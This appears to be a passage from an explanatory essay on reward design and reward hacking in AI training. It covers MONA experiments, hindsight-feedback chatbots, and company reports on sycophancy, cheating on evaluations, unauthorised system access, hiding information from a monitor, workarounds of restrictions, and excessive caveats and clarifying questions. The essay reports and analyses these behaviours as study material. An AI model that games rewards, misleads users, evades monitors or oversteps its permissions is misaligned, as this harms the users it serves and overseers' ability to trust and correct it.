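| Robot arm, with gravity | 99.3% | 14.7% | 0.6% |

The new method also learned faster. It reached 90% success at landing without wind after about 20,000 steps, while PPO with the usual reward needed 520,000.

The last column shows that identical feedback can work well one step at a time and fail completely when training adds it up. The formula may explain why, though Yang doesn't test this. Suppose the recommended speed for the arm is always 1 towards the target. An arm moving away at speed 1 scores 2 for turning round. It then swings past the target, so it is moving away again, but it loses nothing for this because only the recommended direction changed. Turning round again scores another 2. An arm resting on the target scores 0, so an agent that adds up its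 scores should keep swinging. This would be another positive circuit, like those people create by praising every good move. In the gaps task, the agent that added up its scores behaved consistently with this explanation. With moderate wind, it used its thrusters on 115 of 116 steps and passed much closer to the edges than the agent that took each score singly.

Principles for each step can also leave the result unrewarded. In windy conditions, about half of the failed landings by Yang's spacecraft were flights that ran out of time before touching the ground. The principles recommended speeds for the descent but included no reward for landing. The designer also has to know roughly how to do the task. A spacecraft's speed is easy to measure, but it is less clear what quantity a conversation should change, or what value to recommend for it.

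### MONA

Some reward hacks require a combination of steps. Suppose the kitchen robot puts a tall plant in the doorway in the morning, and at six o'clock the plant hides a dirty counter from the inspector. Neither moving the plant nor leaving the mess in plain view earns anything by itself. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, and designed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) to prevent it.

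Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action $a$ in state $s$ to maximise the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state $s'$. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's approval $r^A$, which is a judgement of how much the action improves future prospects:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The approval may come from a person, a hand-written rule or an AI judge, but it must not depend on what happens later. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −0.1 for moving the plant, and the move leads to a reward of 1 in the evening. Ordinary training credits the move with 0.9. Under MONA, the overseer sees no reason why a plant in the doorway would help with cleaning, so she gives the move an approval of 0 and it scores −0.1. She doesn't have to recognise the trick, because she doesn't reward any plan whose purpose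 she can't see. Raters who follow the regret model already give this kind of forward-looking feedback.

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. An AI judge rewarded valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, one model trained in the ordinary way was given the problem of sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they believe affected its learning in subtle ways.

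In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a rewarded decision and −1 for any other, a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Models trained in the ordinary way exceeded this limit while a monitor found almost nothing to penalise. They had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, these models' scores fell sharply, while the MONA models' scores stayed about the same, close to the limit.

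The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary models still hid nationality in the tone of their summaries, so the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. The researchers attribute it to the original model's reluctance to mention nationality at all.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so this trick earned at least 1.5, while the intended behaviour earned less than 1. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the original study, agents trained with ordinary PPO ended up using this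 trick in 91.5% of cases. MONA agents used it in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

In the language experiments, both methods used exactly the same rewards. They differed only in whether the second step's reward affected what the model learned about the first step, so the results can't come from better supervision. Overseeing was easier in the grid experiment, because the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. They also started one MONA agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. It unlearned this about as fast as other agents learned the task from scratch, which shows that MONA can remove a hack that an agent has already found.

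MONA doesn't help with hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that looks up the expected output for each test. A chatbot could still flatter its user within one reply. MONA also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning adds, so a model might keep bad habits from earlier training.

The drawback is that the agent learns only the long-term plans that its overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a blunder. A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. If approval equals the return that she would expect from taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as she would, because it picks the best first step every time. But suppose she could earn 6 after action A and 5 after action B, while a plan she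 doesn't understand would earn 10 after B. The agent chooses A and gives up 4. This is a loss if the plan is brilliant but a good thing if the 10 comes from a faulty reward, and she can't tell which is the case. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' hacks.

### Feedback after the consequences

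MONA relies on someone's ability to judge where an action will lead. A reward that covers more behaviour requires less of this foresight. For example, a reward for a whole conversation can credit a clarifying question with the excellent answer that follows, without anyone having to predict that answer. In 2024, Shani and others developed reinforcement learning from preferences over several turns of conversation. But a reward for the conversation doesn't cover what happens afterwards, and a conversation that ends well can still lead to a bad decision.

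In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot was given the price and eight features of each of three products, while the shopper had to ask for this information. They measured the shopper's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 when a suitable option was available for $400 gives 0.8.

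A larger language model played the shopper and rated the conversations. When chatbots learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, the ratings rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, though neither did. In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulated the purchase and its result before the shopper rated the conversation. The chatbot could no longer raise its rating by creating false hopes, because the simulated result didn't depend on its claims.

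Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot, with 100 people assigned to each. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
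| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they saw the results, so collecting more immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. With 100 people per chatbot, the 0.59 gap in utility is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the experiment used only ten shopping scenarios, with answers written in advance, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller for other products. Shoppers who didn't buy anything also learned nothing new afterwards, so this kind of hindsight wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

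Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes can bring back the hacks that MONA prevents. They tested this in the loan task by having an untrained copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the reward for that decision as approval. The trained model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to the tone. Training still optimised only one step at a time, but the approval now included the result of the next step.

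The two findings are compatible. In the shopping task, outcomes were scored correctly, but the chatbot could distort the shopper's forecast of them. In the loan task, the outcome score itself rewarded discrimination, so more information about outcomes made the discrimination worse. A reward that covers more behaviour can take consequences into account, but it leaves the agent free to choose the means. Covering less behaviour constrains the means, but the reward then depends on how well the judge can predict consequences.

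### Settings between the extremes

A designer can also train an agent to optimise reward over a few steps and leave later consequences to the overseer's approval. In Camera Dropbox, agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera. If the approval contained a lot of random error, agents that optimised over very few steps often failed to do the task at all. Even with large errors, an intermediate horizon produced good performance without camera blocking. Longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one. Nobody can know in advance how many steps the shortest hack in a real task will take, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess.

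They also rank sources of approval by how much these depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. She could instead judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, which is less restrictive and still quite safe. She could also ask a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead her to approve the trick. Approval depends most on outcomes when she watches the whole episode and approves whatever earned the most reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

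Heath began to test approval that a program has to learn. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the trick, and the difference served as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that seldom gets a box into the hole provides little evidence of whether it would use the trick, so a test of learned approval has to train the agent until it is competent.

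## What deployed systems learned from their rewards

AI companies rarely publish the rewards they use, so outsiders mostly learn about them from reports companies write after noticing a fault. One of the most detailed reports covers an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used in early 2025.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

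OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Separate tests can easily miss a combined effect of this kind. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering reply by 2. The frank reply still scores 1 point higher with either change alone, but the flattering reply scores 1 point higher when both are made.

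Thumbs-up ratings can favour a harmful habit even if every user rates sincerely, because users rate replies before they see the outcome, as in the shopping experiment. Someone planning to put her savings into a shop may discuss the plan fifty times and approve of fifty enthusiastic replies, but none of those ratings reflects the combined effect of the encouragement.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

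| Check | What it measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and answers in high-stakes situations | These tests didn't target flattery |
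| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |

The user trial measured the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it wasn't an independent check. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The investigation reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but lost the argument when trials showed that users kept coming back.

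The flattery and the new thumbs reward are both documented, but OpenAI inferred the link between them, in what it called an early assessment. Withdrawing the update reversed all its changes at once, so the withdrawal doesn't show which of them contributed to the flattery. OpenAI's accounts include no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward. The problem also seems to have started before the April update, so the reward may have strengthened a tendency the model already had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe emails that reached OpenAI's leaders in March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

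OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that people come to regret, but it might not help with flattery, which can keep people satisfied for a long time.

### Goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI also compared answers to the same training tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

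That is more direct evidence about a reward than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness.

The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but during training its mentions of goblins also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate rose from 1 in 100 replies to 5 in 100 with the instructions, it might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 without them. OpenAI suggests that later training helped spread the habit, because developers reuse model-written answers as examples for models to imitate. The company found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

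OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often, but OpenAI attributes this drop to retiring the personality, so it doesn't show the effect of removing the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality as an option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool. If a later model didn't mention goblins, that still wouldn't show whether removing the reward was responsible, because OpenAI changed the reward and the examples together.

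### Ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor, a programming software company, trains its coding model Composer on its users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes two behaviours that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues traced to the design of the reward.

Cursor's Composer model uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model sent a tool an invalid request, and Composer began sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while an invalid request brings no penalty. Discarded examples can't reinforce anything directly, so presumably training made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, and invalid requests became more likely as a result. Cursor fixed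 this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Composer's other habit was asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's reward therefore encouraged too many clarifying questions, whereas the reward for single replies in the earlier chatbot example could undervalue a good one. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

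In both cases, developers found and fixed a fault in the reward. Jackson and colleagues chart the editing rate over time but give no figures for the recovery and describe no parallel run with the old reward. They also write that Composer "figured out" how to avoid a bad score, though simple trial and error could have produced the same behaviour.

They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because users report each attempt as a bug. This is plausible for broken requests, which leave the user without a working program, but less so for flattery, which users may reward instead of reporting.

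### Anthropic's search for a cause

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reward for honesty. While training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model was earning this reward by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because other training tasks did. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model, but it doesn't report how often the habits came back.

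Anthropic also investigated several incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, it suggested that training tasks that rewarded cheating were partly responsible. A model it deliberately trained on such tasks behaved much worse in simulations, but this doesn't establish what caused the original incidents.

In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic looked for the origin of a fault it calls biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. If training had rewarded this habit, it should have become more common over time. But in the training of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, milder forms fell from 3.4% of episodes early on to 2.0% near the end. Anthropic found no single root cause.

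The many training tasks that take place in simulations may have contributed, since a model that assumes it is in a simulation will usually be right during training. As with the coin at the end of the level, the model has little reason to learn the difference between simulated and real situations if training rarely includes real ones. Anthropic considers this a possible source of bias, not an established cause.

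It also compared two versions of Mythos 5 that branched off from the same point midway through reinforcement learning. One trained on more tasks that taught appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding the model for giving up when a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released version about 4.1. Their common starting point had scored about 5.2.

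This comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than the other company reports, but the released version was also trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. If the other version wasn't, part of the difference could come from that penalty. Anthropic had left out an early set of these boundary tasks partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company chose it for release. It now considers this a mistake.

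### When cheating changes the score

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, couldn't reliably estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

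Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. The last column of the table shows its success rate under each way of counting.

| Cheating counts as | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 40% |
| No attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 57% |
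| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 70% |

In the example, tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two rules. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR detected cheating more often in the OpenAI model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR studied the model's behaviour and not its training rewards, so this doesn't show that OpenAI had rewarded cheating. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

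A model that exploits a test may have learned a few shortcuts without representing the score at all. To find out whether models act on their beliefs about scoring, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style $f$ while the developer prefers the alternative. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

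$$\text{grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader rewards } f) - P(f \mid \text{grader rewards the alternative})$$

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. As a check, the researchers measured a model that others had trained to exploit tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

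They then applied the method to model versions from several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while preferences between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In honesty tests, beliefs about what the grader rewarded also affected the late version's behaviour much more than the early version's. This supports Christiano's argument that systems which understand their situation may come to pursue whatever they expect to be rewarded. But these versions had no safety training, so the results don't establish how the released o3 behaved. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

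### Persistence against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI was using internally and had designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to publish them. The model got past the restrictions and published the results. OpenAI paused access to the model.

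The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It reports that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, but gives no figures. Forgetting might explain the unwanted publication, since the model also had a later instruction to follow, but it doesn't explain another case, in which the model openly said it was working around a security check.

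OpenAI doesn't attribute the persistence to any particular reward. A reward for finishing difficult tasks could produce it, because an agent that gives up at every obstacle finishes fewer of them, but the company hasn't published a comparison that tests this. Its new monitor reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can still lead to a result nobody would approve. In a replay of a few earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor.

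### Why the reward is hard to isolate

Outsiders can't repeat these investigations without the rewards, and even a developer may not know exactly what its reward function scored. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8% of Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. Anthropic had meant to keep this reasoning out of the reward so that models wouldn't learn to hide it. The error also affected two other models before anyone noticed it. In a separate review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks.

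Companies also change many things at once. OpenAI often combines many small adjustments into a single update, so a habit that appears afterwards has many possible causes. A faulty reward may not be one of them, even when it is the obvious explanation, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that it didn't cause Claude's blackmail. To isolate a reward's effect, a developer would have to train several models with that reward and several without it, keeping everything else the same. The developer would need several of each because results vary between runs. When Anthropic compared its two original versions of Mythos 5 before release, the difference in their alignment scores was no larger than the variation it had seen between earlier runs.

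Finally, companies report failures that somebody has noticed. Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count, but a slight tendency to agree with users is harder to spot because no particular word marks it. Companies also have little reason to investigate a reward that seems to work. We therefore can't tell from published cases how often a thumbs-up reward makes a chatbot flatter people, because we don't know how many other models trained on such ratings without developing the habit, or developed it without anyone noticing.
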